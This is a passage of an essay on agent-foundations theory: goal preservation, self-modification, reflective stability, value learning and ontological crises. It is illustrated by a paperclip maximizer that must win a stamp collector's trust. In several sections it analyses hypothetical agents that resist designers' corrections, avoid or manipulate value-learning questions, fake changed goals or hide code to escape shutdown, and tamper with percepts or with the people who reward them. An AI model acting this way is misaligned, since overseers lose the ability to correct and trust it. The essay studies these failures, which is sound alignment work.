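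This suggests that the realistic formula is the natural way to extend ordinary expected utility to self-modification. The original formula has one U, which applies to every outcome, however far off. An agent is realistic if it keeps this U and its world model correctly predicts its own later behaviour. B's success as a collector doesn't affect such an agent's choice. If stamps became even more plentiful and the 0.9 rose to 0.99, A would still compare 0.3 with 0.05.

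### Changes that cost nothing

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard reached a similar conclusion earlier, with an extra assumption. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), he considers an agent that chooses an action and its next policy together, scoring them with its current utility function. His Proposition 4 states that this agent will not modify itself, as long as it changes its policy only for a strict improvement. He asks why an agent would go to the effort of modifying itself for no gain.

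Hibbard's proof is by contradiction. If the agent would do strictly better at some point by switching to another policy, then after some possible observation, that policy must lead to a strictly better combination of action and next policy than the agent's own policy does. This is impossible because the agent's own policy, by definition, always selects the best combination available.

Requiring a strict improvement matters when two options tie. The ignorant version of A scores both of its options at 0.3, so under Hibbard's rule it would keep its goals only because the rule breaks ties against self-modification. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's conclusion also holds for ignorant agents. He shows that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, but other optimal policies might. Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, however the agent breaks ties.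 This is a better guarantee for safety, which requires ruling out failures rather than just showing that they can be avoided.

However, Theorem 16 does not rule out modifications that are no worse by A's current goals. A could, for example, rewrite its policy to run faster while choosing the same actions. It could also adopt a policy that makes as many paperclips as before but breaks ties in favour of stamps. If A picked up this preference for stamps by modelling B, it would have adopted a little of B's values.

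A realistic agent has no incentive either to make this change or to avoid it. Hibbard's rule would prevent it, and so would even a tiny loss of utility from editing the file. The change is harmless to someone who cares only about the supply of paperclips, but it is a small exception to the stability of A's own preferences.

Hibbard argues that an agent can still improve its predictions even if, as Proposition 4 implies, it never changes its policy. The agent has to learn a better prediction model from its history, and the framework already includes this kind of learning. It can't assess a better model by looking forward, because it would have to use its existing model to make the forecast.

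A change to the utility function is different because the agent can use its current goals to judge the expected results. This is a reason to treat P and U differently, besides the designer having put them in separate files. When A's forecasts about B fail, A has evidence that P needs revising. Observing B can't give A similar evidence that it was wrong to want paperclips, because U is its only standard for judging that.

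### Where the incentive stops

Theorem 16 holds only "on-policy", meaning for the actions the agent chooses. Suppose A adopts a policy that includes an instruction to collect stamps if A ever burns down the wire mill. A would never choose to burn down the mill, so the instruction doesn't lower its expected utility, and the theorem allows it. Surprising news can't trigger the instruction, because the theorem covers every sequence of percepts. But a mechanical fault might make A knock over a lamp and burn down the mill, and A would then start collecting stamps.

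Another assumption is that the agent's modifications affect what it observes only through its later actions. Hibbard similarly assumes that the environment can't read or write the agent's program. This is reasonable when the agent's internals are private and secure. If a second agent can inspect the first agent's code and will deal only with agents whose goals it likes, the assumption fails, and adopting different goals may help the first agent achieve its current ones.

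Everitt and colleagues consider only changes that the agent makes to itself, not the possibility that someone else rewrites its utility function. Omohundro expects agents to defend against this by strengthening their security and learning to detect deception, but an agent that wants to prevent a change may still fail. If B is a better programmer than A, B may be able to install a love of stamps in A however strongly A objects.

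The theorem also doesn't stop an agent from interfering with its percepts. The chess agent won't change its utility function, but it might alter the chess program so that it receives a high reward without winning. Hibbard discusses Ring and Orseau's formal version of this problem, in which an agent can use a "delusion box" to change its observations before they reach it. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent that maximizes reward would use the box.

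Omohundro's answer is to state the goal in terms of the world. A robot that wants the number in its register of games won to be as large as possible can just increase the number, but this doesn't help a robot that wants to win games. Hibbard develops this idea by defining utility over the agent's model of its environment. In one of his examples, the agent scores a point whenever its action matches the next value of a variable it observes. It can predict that value correctly on three steps out of four and must guess on the other. It averages 0.875 points per step if it observes the variable accurately and 0.5 if it deludes itself, so it has a reason to keep observing. He offers this as an example, not as a proof about agents in general.

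Even an agent with a goal about the world can sometimes achieve it by manipulating people. Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, discusses agents that get their reward from people and could increase it by altering those people. Similarly, agent C, which wants B to have whatever B wants, could make B easier to please. This wouldn't change C's utility function, so goal-content integrity gives C no reason to refrain.

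Because of this incentive, a realistic agent would also resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in U, and if they wanted it to learn its values over time, it might try to stop the learning. Everitt and colleagues add that the agent may remove the routine that makes it explore, since trying apparently inferior actions usually lowers expected utility. Agents often need to try such actions to find out whether their world model is wrong, so without exploration A could keep its goals perfectly and still remain mistaken about B for ever.

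The proofs also assume a lot about what the agent knows and can compute. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard restates his proposition with the explicit condition that the agent has enough resources to do the calculations. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows what each modification will do, and they call relaxing this assumption an important next step.

A real agent would often have to guess what a change would do. Suppose someone offers A a new routine for predicting B that is faster than the old one but also rewrites part of U. If A knows about the side effect, it will weigh the paperclips gained from better predictions against those lost by having different goals, and will probably refuse. If A thinks the routine only improves its predictions, it will install it because it expects to make more paperclips. Goal-content integrity is therefore an incentive to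 prevent only those changes that the agent foresees and recognises as changes to its goals.

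## Reflective stability and reasons to take on another's values

Goal-content integrity is only an incentive for an agent to preserve its goals. As the wiki page *preference stability* points out, an agent may have this incentive but know of no way to improve itself that would preserve its goals. Whether an agent able to change its design would keep it depends on the whole design, including its beliefs and its rule for choosing actions as well as its goals.

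### Designs that approve of themselves

An agent is reflectively stable in some respect if, when it can rewrite its code or build a successor, it chooses only designs that resemble it in that respect. Another wiki page, *reflective stability*, contrasts this with a weaker property, reflective consistency. Suppose an agent accepts any plan it expects to yield at least 50 paperclips. It would approve of building another agent with the same rule, so it is reflectively consistent. But its rule is not reflectively stable, because it would also approve of building an agent that makes as many paperclips as possible, which meets the same standard. A's goal is stable, because a paperclip maximizer normally builds only other paperclip maximizers.

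An agent's goals can be stable even if its decision rule is not. Suppose that, in a version of Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor offers A two boxes. The open box holds wire for 10 paperclips. The closed box holds wire for 1,000 if the predictor expected A to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory, which scores an action by what it brings about, recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can't alter what is already inside. The predictor foresees this, so A gets 10 paperclips. If A could rewrite itself before the predictor examined it, A would install a rule that takes only the closed box. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, regard a decision theory that recommends its own replacement as in some sense inconsistent. A would still keep U, since it would change the rule only to get more paperclips.

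### Trusting a successor

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that A knows what each modification will do. This assumption is hard to satisfy if the modified A will be cleverer, since A can't work out in advance every choice a better planner will make. A then has to trust its successor on more general grounds.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013 with "tiling" agents, which approve of building agents very like themselves, goals included, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. The post that announced the work, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, explains that their agents acted on mathematical proofs because a valid proof from true axioms adds no separate risk of disaster each time an agent modifies itself. Such risks add up over many modifications. With a 1 per cent risk each time, for example, an agent that rewrote itself 100 times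 would have only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding disaster.

But relying on proofs creates a problem that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named the Löbian obstacle. Suppose A's successor will take any action it can prove is good, using the same proof system as A. To approve of the successor, A must show that any action this system proves good is good. By Löb's theorem, a proof system of this kind can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. A could therefore trust only those of the successor's conclusions that it had already reached. It could trust a successor with a weaker proof system, but then each generation's system would be weaker than the last.

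Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle in some settings but left the problem open for agents that reason with probabilities. The difficulty also arises outside self-modifying machines. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and offers two logics that avoid the inconsistency.

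Demski and colleagues begin by observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They define trust as not preferring to modify another agent when given the chance, and they prove that certain expected utility maximizers trust their later selves in this sense. The proof relies on strong assumptions. One is that the agent can estimate the value of its future choice as well as if it knew what the choice would be, which is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. So nobody yet has a realistic account of how A could be sure that a much cleverer version of itself would still work for paperclips.

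### A wrong goal can also be stable

Even a complete account would not show that A's goal was the one its designers intended. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he foresees the killings and opposes them. A paperclip maximizer would refuse a pill that made it like Gandhi for the same kind of reason. Many different goals are stable in this way, so we can't use stability to determine which of them an agent ought to have.

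Some faults tend to disappear as an agent improves. If an agent plays poker badly, its own goals give it a reason to learn to play better. But if its designers wanted it to promote human flourishing and it wants paperclips instead, it may never correct this, however intelligent it becomes, because nothing is wrong by its own standards. Yudkowsky thinks faults in an agent's decision theory and prior probabilities (those it holds before seeing any evidence) may persist for the same reason.

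Suppose A has come to value stamps, through an accident or because an earlier hedonistic version of it installed B's utility function. If A is now a realistic agent, it will protect that value as carefully as it would once have protected the value it placed on paperclips. We therefore can't tell whether A has adopted B's goals by asking whether it endorses the goals it has. We would have to compare how it ranks outcomes now with how it ranked them before.

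### Learning what to value

One response is to leave U unfinished and let the agent learn its values from people. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, explains why such an agent may prefer to stop learning or to steer what it learns. His agent considers several possible utility functions. If C(u) is the claim that *u* is the correct one, the agent values a possible world *w* at

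U(w) = Σ u(w) P(C(u)|w)

where the sum runs over the candidates. The probability depends on *w* because a world includes whatever people have told the agent about its values.

In an example borrowed from a comedy sketch, the agent thinks it equally likely that cakes or deaths are the right thing to value. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which is right. If it doesn't ask, it will cause the deaths, because their expected value is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and the cake's is only 0.5. If it asks, and considers both answers equally likely, it expects either to bake one cake knowing that cakes are good or to cause three deaths knowing that deaths are good. The expected value of asking is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks.

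A small mistake in the design reverses this. If the agent judges its later actions by its present, divided values, the cake is worth 0.5 and the deaths are worth 1.5 even after the programmers have answered. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1, and the agent prefers not to ask.

The correct formula has a subtler problem. Suppose the agent has worked out that the programmers will say "cake". Asking leads to one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it will remain uncertain and cause three deaths, worth 1.5, so it avoids the question. If it could make three cakes or one death, asking would be worth 3, and it would make an effort to get the answer. Armstrong calls this motivated value selection. An agent with a good model of its teachers could steer their answers by asking leading questions, choosing moments when they are tired, or bribing them.

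This agent doesn't have to violate goal-content integrity, since the formula for U(w) never changes. But it ranks a world where nobody answered and three people died above a world where the programmers said "cake" and it baked a cake. Keeping U separate from the world model doesn't prevent this, because the fault is in what U rewards.

Armstrong's first remedy is "conservation of expected ethics", which requires that no action change the probability the agent expects to assign later to any candidate value being correct. If the agent foresees that the programmers will say "cake", it must already be certain that cake is right, so it gains nothing by not asking. But this condition is not enough. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is which before it acts. Without asking, it expects a utility of 1.5, because it will make three of something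 that has an even chance of being good. If asking would teach it that the right value is the harder one to satisfy, it would expect only 1, so it avoids asking. Yet the condition is still met, because cakes and deaths each keep an expected probability of 0.5. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact the agent might learn. He doesn't know how to build an agent that meets this requirement, which may also be too strict to be useful.

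His other remedy is to make the agent indifferent to changes in its values. When an authorised signal replaces *u* with *v*, the agent's new utility is *v*, minus the amount of *v* it expects, plus the amount of *u* it would have expected if the signal had failed. For example, if A expects 100 paperclips without the change and 900 stamps with it, its new utility is the number of stamps, minus 900, plus 100. It expects a utility of 100 either way, so it has no reason to block the change or to bring it about.

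An indifferent agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain by its present values. Armstrong, Nate Soares and others add in a joint paper that it might let the machinery for updating its values decay, or build assistants without any. Its openness to correction is therefore not reflectively stable.

### When changing goals serves them

An agent may also change its goals on purpose. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) starts from three exceptions that Omohundro made to his argument. An agent may change its utility function because it has preferences about the function's form, because the function takes up too much storage, or because others would treat the agent better if they could see the new function. For instance, an agent that visibly cares about revenge may deter attackers even if taking revenge would leave it worse off.

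Bostrom gives similar exceptions. An agent might change its goals to win a partner's trust, or because others prefer it to have different ones. It could also have being compassionate as a final goal, or delete a part of its utility function that it will almost never need.

Miller and colleagues concentrate on dealings with other agents. They give three conditions that probably cover most cases in which an agent would want to change its utility function:

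1. The agent expects to do better by its old utility function if it makes the change.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

They think the first condition is probably both necessary and sufficient, but that it will usually hold only if the other two do.

Miller and colleagues argue that the first condition can hold because the best behaviour may include changing U. This answers the objection that if A would get more paperclips by behaving like an agent with different goals, it could behave that way and keep the goals it has. They imagine a villain with a scanner that reads utility functions, who threatens to destroy everything the agent values unless it changes its utility function. Behaving as if it had changed won't satisfy the villain, because the scanner would detect the old utility function.

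Many useful changes to A's values would not bring them any closer to B's. A might give itself a strong dislike of yielding to blackmail so that blackmailers leave it alone. Or a paperclip maximizer that expects to meet enemies who want to hurt it might visibly give itself a hatred of green paperclips. The enemies would then make green paperclips, and the original maximizer wanted more paperclips of any color.

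### The off switch

A is more likely to adopt B's values when B wants it to. Suppose B can switch A off, in which case A makes no paperclips, and B doesn't trust a machine that cares only about paperclips. If A leaves U unchanged, B will probably switch it off, so A has a 0.2 chance of making 100 paperclips. If A verifiably gives stamps half the weight in U, B will almost certainly let it run. A would then divide its time between the two goals and have a 0.95 chance of making 60 paperclips. The number falls only to 60 because wire gets harder to find as the day goes on.

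By A's original measure, keeping U is worth 0.2 × 100 = 20 paperclips and changing it is worth 0.95 × 60 = 57. A realistic agent makes the change, and would do so as long as the new goals gave it more than a one in three chance of surviving to make 60 paperclips.

This counts as adoption under the test that compares rankings of complete outcomes. The old A preferred 12 paperclips and no stamps to 11 paperclips and 1,000 stamps. The new A scores the first outcome at 6 and the second at 505.5, so it prefers the second. It would keep this preference if B died or gave up collecting, so it is not just going along with B's wishes.

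A would do better still if it could fool B. If fooling B were certain to yield 100 paperclips and failing to fool B yielded none, A would prefer to pretend as long as its chance of success was above 0.57. Miller and colleagues expect other agents to look for evidence that is hard to fake. A might also change U sincerely but hide a program that later restores the old version. The new A would not want this, so it would use resources to search its own code for such a program. Both this search and B's fear that A might revert make the change less valuable.

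### Could a binding policy do the same?

A might instead keep U and commit itself to acting as if it valued stamps. This would also be worth 57 if A did exactly what the modified A would do and B believed that it would. But an ordinary promise may not last, because once B has thrown away the switch, a paperclip maximizer has no further use for stamps. B can foresee this, so the promise doesn't reassure B.

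Some agents could keep the promise without changing their goals. Under updateless decision theory, an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a reliable predictor who tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100 if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying looks like a loss. But before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45, so an updateless agent pays. Similarly, an updateless A would go on collecting stamps after B had thrown away the switch, even though its only terminal goal was still paperclips, because being that kind of agent is worth 57 paperclips instead of 20.

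Demski and colleagues prove that an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided the value of a policy depends only on the behaviour it produces. Every policy that involves self-modification has an alternative that produces the same outward behaviour without it, and by assumption the two are worth the same. The villain with the scanner violates this assumption by rewarding the agent for what is in U. So whether A has a reason to adopt B's values, or only to serve them, depends largely on what B can check.

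B may be able to check A's values but not its policy. U might be a short file, while the program that plans A's actions is too long for anyone to follow. Miller and colleagues suggest that agents could submit their code to a program that reveals only their utility functions. Policies are also hard to specify. A contract for stamps would have to cover forgeries, postal strikes and much else that nobody has thought of, and a paperclip maximizer would look for gaps in it. An agent that values stamps for their own sake has no reason to exploit those gaps, so A may have to change U to win B's trust. B would still need to know that A's planner uses the file and that A won't edit it again.

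In other cases B can check A's policy but not the values behind it. A's goals might be scattered through code that nobody can interpret, while B can inspect a lock that releases wire to A only when stamps arrive. If the lock reassures B, A has no reason to change U. Changing U without the lock would be worse than doing nothing, because B couldn't see the change. A would still have only a 0.2 chance of surviving, but would then make 60 paperclips instead of 100, lowering the expected number from 20 to 12.

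If B can check both, A will usually prefer the binding policy because it lets A offer B the minimum B will accept. A policy that satisfied B and left A time to make 80 paperclips would be worth 0.95 × 80 = 76. If B can check neither, A may have to rely on its reputation. Miller and colleagues point out that the ability to modify oneself weakens reputation, because an agent that has cheated can win back trust by changing its utility function. Refusing to change may also look suspicious. Miller and colleagues compare this to a world where anyone can cast a spell on themselves that visibly compels them to tell the truth, and people distrust those who don't.

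### Merged utility functions

B can change too. Suppose that A, working alone, expects 40 paperclips and B expects 40 stamps, because each spends much of its time guarding against the other. If both adopt a utility function that weights paperclips and stamps equally, they can stop guarding and expect 60 of each. Each gains by its original standard. This bargain changes what they want, which protects each of them from being cheated later.

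Miller and colleagues note that such bargains lead to some "conservation of preferences". A halves the weight it puts on paperclips, but B, which put none on them, now gives them half of its own. They admit that this goes somewhat against the spirit of their conclusion that agents would be willing to change their goals.

The merger can still end badly for A. In one of their examples, with stamps substituted for thumbtacks, a powerful newcomer loves stamps, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless A and B adopt its tastes. Suppose war would leave 20 paperclips and 20 stamps, while giving in would yield 200 stamps and no paperclips. By the merged function, war is worth 20 and giving in is worth 100, so A and B give in, and A now wants paperclips destroyed. A chose freely both to merge and to give in, and each change was an improvement by the goals it had at the time.

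A could guard against this by adding a strong aversion to any later change that its original goals would oppose. But A would want to allow changes that those goals favour, and B has little reason to trust a fondness for stamps that the next change could remove.

Miller and colleagues take this idea to an extreme. If many equally advanced agents compete for the means of survival, don't coordinate, and die if they fall slightly behind, each may have to give nearly all the weight in its utility function to whatever makes others treat it well. The agents might even converge on almost the same utility function, though Miller and colleagues stress that this is only a possibility. Competition would favour the values most useful for influencing others, which might not be values that any of the agents started with.

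### Two versions of the orthogonality thesis

These cases bear on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Miller and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which this is true in any environment, from a weak version, in which almost any pairing of intelligence and goal has some environment where the two are compatible. They reject only the strong version. If A were not intelligent enough to see the advantage of changing, it would remain a pure paperclip maximizer until B switched it off, while a more intelligent A would give weight to stamps. If A were by far the most powerful agent around, it could ignore B's opinion of it and remain a pure paperclip maximizer at any level of intelligence.

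This is a fairly limited objection to Bostrom. A brilliant machine that wants only paperclips can exist in B's workshop, but it will not want to keep that goal for long. More intelligence doesn't always make A more likely to give up its original goal, because a still cleverer A might be able to fool B and so keep it.

A changes its utility function because it expects the change to produce more paperclips, not because understanding B has shown it that stamps are worth wanting. If B couldn't reach the switch and A had a 0.95 chance of making 100 paperclips with U unchanged, keeping U would be worth 95 and changing it 57, so A would keep U however detailed its model of B was. If a coin collector held the switch instead, the same reasoning would lead A to value coins. Learning about B changes only P, and A then uses its old utility function to choose the edit.

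## What a utility function over a world model refers to

If the things that U counts as paperclips changed, A could end up pursuing something else even if it had refused every bargain and never edited the file that holds U. Premise 4 rules this out, and writing U(s) makes the premise look safe because it takes the outcome *s* as given. In a working agent, *s* has to be something the agent can represent, and the designers have to decide what kind of thing that is.

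### Percepts or inferred states

The designers could define utility over percepts, so that A would value camera images with many paperclips in them. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, works roughly like this, since it tries to maximize the values that arrive through a reward channel. De Blanc (2011) points out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that the set of possible percept sequences does not change when an agent revises its picture of the world. A utility function over percepts therefore never needs a new interpretation.

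The drawback is that A can get the images without the paperclips. Suppose A can either spend the day bending wire into 100 paperclips or tape a photograph of 1,000 paperclips over its lens. If U counts the paperclips in the image, the photograph gives a utility of 1,000 and bending wire gives 100. Ring and Orseau's delusion box generalizes this trick. De Blanc finds utility over percepts unsatisfactory because designers care about what the agent does to its environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that.

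Hibbard's alternative, utility over the agent's model of its environment, works in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations, and then computes utility from the states of that model. It usually can't tell exactly which states the environment has been in, so it averages over the possibilities. In simplified form, the utility of a history *h* is

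U(h) = Σ P(z|h) u(z)

where *z* is a possible sequence of states in the model, P(z|h) is its probability given the history, and u(z) is its value, which for A is the number of paperclips. A's model includes A's own camera, so A can predict that the photograph will change the image but add nothing to the workshop. Taping it up now scores 0, and bending wire scores 100. A can also care about paperclips that none of its sensors will ever detect, such as those in a sealed crate.

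But U now depends on P for what its terms refer to as well as for probabilities, even if the designers keep U in a separate file. An agent that learns its model from experience starts with no internal state that represents paperclips, so its designers can't assign utilities to such states in advance. Hibbard proposes writing the utility function as a specification that the agent matches to structures in the model it learns. He accepts that such a specification makes assumptions about the environment and would fail in some environments, but he expects the approach to work for agents that people design to act in the physical world.

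### Values as functions of latent variables

John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, examines this dependence in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He takes an idealised expected utility maximizer as a stand-in for a human being. Its world model is a network of variables, with arrows running from causes to effects, and it chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

E[u(X) | do(a)]

Here X stands for the variables in the model, and do(a) means that the agent performs *a* and the effects follow along the arrows.

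Most of these variables are latent, meaning that the agent infers them rather than observing them directly. A person's eyes provide something like counts of photons, but the person's world model contains trees, rocks and other people. Some latent variables would remain uncertain even to a perfect reasoner, which couldn't, for example, work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

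The agent only needs to know how *u* changes with the variables its actions influence, and never has to calculate the whole of *u*. It can leave the rest of the model unexpanded until a decision depends on it. So a person can value the happiness of strangers they will never meet or even think about.

People who care about strangers' happiness value the actual happiness, not their own estimate of it. If a friend went missing ten years ago, you may hope that the friend has had a good life since, even though you will never find out. You have to act on estimates, but being deceived into thinking the friend is happy wouldn't give you what you hoped for.

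Wentworth shows how an AI could go wrong by confusing a world's value to a person with the person's estimate of that value. The AI tries to learn what someone values by showing them pictures from different possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. In other worlds, the pictures include news footage of mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI could conclude that people mind genocides only when they get into the news, because it has learned what changes the person's estimate instead of what the person values.

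One remedy is to have the AI describe its possible actions and ask the person to rank them. This also fails if the person can't predict what the actions would do, or has no place for them in their world model. Someone from a premodern society, for example, might have no concept that fits genetic engineering.

An AI cannot always aim at the true values of the variables a person cares about, because some of them may correspond to nothing outside the person's world model. Suppose a person wants ghosts to be happy, and not merely to believe that they are. The variable "how happy the ghosts are" has a role in the person's model, but there are no ghosts for it to describe. Wentworth says that talk of human values "actually being satisfied" is a type error, like giving text to a function that expects a number. The utility function's inputs are parts of a model, and the world might contain nothing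 of the right kind.

He calls the general difficulty the pointers problem. An agent's latent variables seem, to the agent, to be things in the world. The problem is to say what, if anything, each variable corresponds to in the environment or in another world model, and what "corresponds" means.

Many latent variables presumably correspond to something in the world. Trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and even an alien with a very different world model could notice that examining one tree tells it a lot about others. But a helper who wants to serve someone's values has to choose which world model to use. The person's own model will give wrong predictions wherever it is wrong, while a better model may not contain the variables that the person's values depend on.

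Learning that ghosts don't exist may do little to disturb an agent's goals. If the happiness of ghosts is one small term in its utility function, the discovery removes that term and leaves the rest unchanged. If the agent had already included worlds without ghosts among its hypotheses and assigned them utilities, the discovery would be ordinary learning. A harder case is a person who is honest, works hard and looks after their family because they believe their ancestors' ghosts are watching, and who has never considered what would matter if nobody was. Their old values may not determine how they should go on, and the same is true of an agent that arrives at a model its designers never thought of.

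The pointers problem also applies to representing another agent's values. If B's utility function takes the latent variables of B's world model as inputs, A can't fully represent it without representing some of B's concepts too. Suppose B collects lucky stamps. A can learn which stamps B will call lucky, and trade on that basis, without having a variable for luck in its own world model. But A couldn't say which stamps really are lucky, however well it predicted B.

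A could not learn everything about B's values by watching B's choices either. Wentworth points out that an agent's choices give no evidence of how it values things they don't affect. A could observe B for a lifetime and never learn how much B cares about the happiness of people on the other side of the world.

### Using a utility function and mentioning it

In 2017 Abram Demski, who later co-wrote *Understanding Trust*, distinguished an easy problem from a hard one in keeping an agent pointed at the right values. The easy problem is that an agent might tamper with its own utility function to get higher scores. It is easy because a known design avoids it. The realistic agents described by Everitt and colleagues judge every future by their current utility function.

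Demski compares this with the difference between using a word and mentioning it. "Paperclips are made of wire" uses the word "paperclips" to talk about paperclips, while "'Paperclips' has ten letters" mentions the word to talk about the word itself. If an agent's goal is for its utility function to return a high number, the goal mentions the function. The function is then one more object in the world, and the agent can satisfy its goal by replacing the function with one that always returns a high number. An agent that applies the function to each future it predicts is using the function.

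In the hard problem, the designers want the agent to pursue something nobody can write down as a function, such as a person's values. They can only describe it, for example as "whatever B values", and leave the agent to find out what fits the description. Evaluating futures with the current utility function preserves that description, but doesn't ensure that it refers to what the designers meant. As agent C showed, an agent with this goal might also change B's wants to ones that are easier to satisfy.

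Designers could try to convey what they mean through feedback. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) show a limit to this for training an AI to report its beliefs honestly. In their example, a system answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers can check its answers about temperature, but they have no measurement of sunshine, so their rewards can't depend directly on whether the sun was shining. An honest system would give its best guess about the sunshine, while another system might give whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. If the developers' judgements are always correct during training, the two systems can behave identically then and differ only later.

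Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training method that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce the honest system. So even perfect feedback on everything the developers can see may not determine what the system's answers refer to when they are about things the developers can't see. Such training could still usually succeed, and the proof doesn't rule out methods that examine a system's internal workings.

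Some of the difficulty in pointing at values comes from the agent being part of the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the obstacles this creates for theories of rational action, which traditionally treat the agent as cleanly separated from its environment. Wentworth's idealised agent keeps that separation and still runs into the pointers problem. A runs into it too, even though its designers wrote down a function that counts paperclips, which seems to leave only the easy problem. A applies that function to every future it predicts, but the function takes states of A's world model as inputs. If A replaces the model with a better one, it may not be able to apply the current function to the new states.

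### The corridor with an extra place

De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of objects and states its world model uses to describe the world. In his example, an agent that knows classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. It can't plan until it decides how its goal applies to the new states.

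His proposal is to leave the old utility function alone and translate the new states into old ones. Let φ be a map that takes a state of the new ontology and returns a probability for each state of the old one. The utility of a new state *t* is then

U′(t) = Σ φ(s|t) U(s)

where the sum runs over the old states. An agent using this formula looks up which old states *t* resembles and averages their utilities.

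The result now depends on the choice of φ. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states, and to match the states as nearly one for one as possible. He considers simple models with a finite number of hidden states. Each action moves the model from one state to another with given probabilities, and each state produces sensor readings with given probabilities. The agent's actions and sensors stay the same when its model changes, so the two models share them.

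A map between the models is good if each model can be used to simulate the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, the agent can translate its current state into the old model, predict the effect there, and translate the result back with a second map from old states to new ones. The result should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict the same sensor readings. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far an approximate probability distribution is from the true one, and chooses the two maps that minimize the total.

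He tries this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and stays where it is if it tries to walk past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so that place has utility 1 and the others have utility 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places.

De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It found several different solutions that no small step could improve. The middle two columns below show the best solution from 10 runs, with the old places numbered from the left. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing in the third of the four old places.

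| New place | Old places it maps to | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should walk to the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc says the place next to it might be barely defensible, since the corridor is longer than the agent thought, but he finds any other answer counterintuitive.

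The near-even split for the middle place also makes sense. The middle place is two steps from either end. Old place 2 is two steps from the right end but only one from the left, and old place 3 is the other way round. Each therefore gives the right prediction in one direction and the wrong one in the other, so the map divides the probability between them. The difference between 0.503 and 0.496 is probably an accident of the search.

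De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other ontology and back nearly recovers it, which is true at the ends of the corridor but much less so in the middle. By his figures, if an agent starts in the middle of the five places, translating its state there and back gives a probability of only 0.276 that it is still in the middle. It is more likely to be one place to the left (0.360) or one place to the right (0.355). The old model has no middle place, so the translation loses the information that the agent was there.

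He presents the method as a starting point. It is ad hoc, works only for a certain class of models, and would take too much computation for large ones. It also doesn't cover changes to the agent's sensors or motors. He suggests that designers might give an agent a whole family of possible ontologies and translate its utility function into all of them before switching it on. That would prevent crises within the family, but the agent could still learn something that no member of the family describes.

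### What the old function leaves open

The right end is an easy case, because both corridors have exactly one and the agent can see when it is there. The last column of the table shows a harder case. "Third from the left" and "next to the right end" describe the same place in the old corridor but different places in the new one. Under De Blanc's map, the agent goes to the place next to the right end, and the place third from the left has about half as much utility.

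Nothing in the old utility function favours this choice. It assigned 1 to one state and 0 to the others, without specifying whether that state was good because it was two steps from the left end or because it was one step from the right. The designers may have chosen it for a reason, for example because a wall socket is exactly two steps from the left end. If so, the agent will now stand in the wrong place, even though its utility function is unchanged and its world model is more accurate.

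A similar gap appears when the goal is a matter of degree. Suppose the agent wanted to be as far to the right as possible, so the four old places had utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3. De Blanc's map gives the five new places utilities of 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. Another reasonable translation would space them evenly, at 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3. Both put the places in the same order, but they can lead to different choices when the agent is offered a gamble. Suppose it can either stand in the second place for certain or take a 0.3 chance of the right end, with the left end otherwise. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.9 under both translations. The agent would choose the second place on de Blanc's map, where that place has a utility of 1, but would gamble with even spacing, where it has a utility of 0.75.

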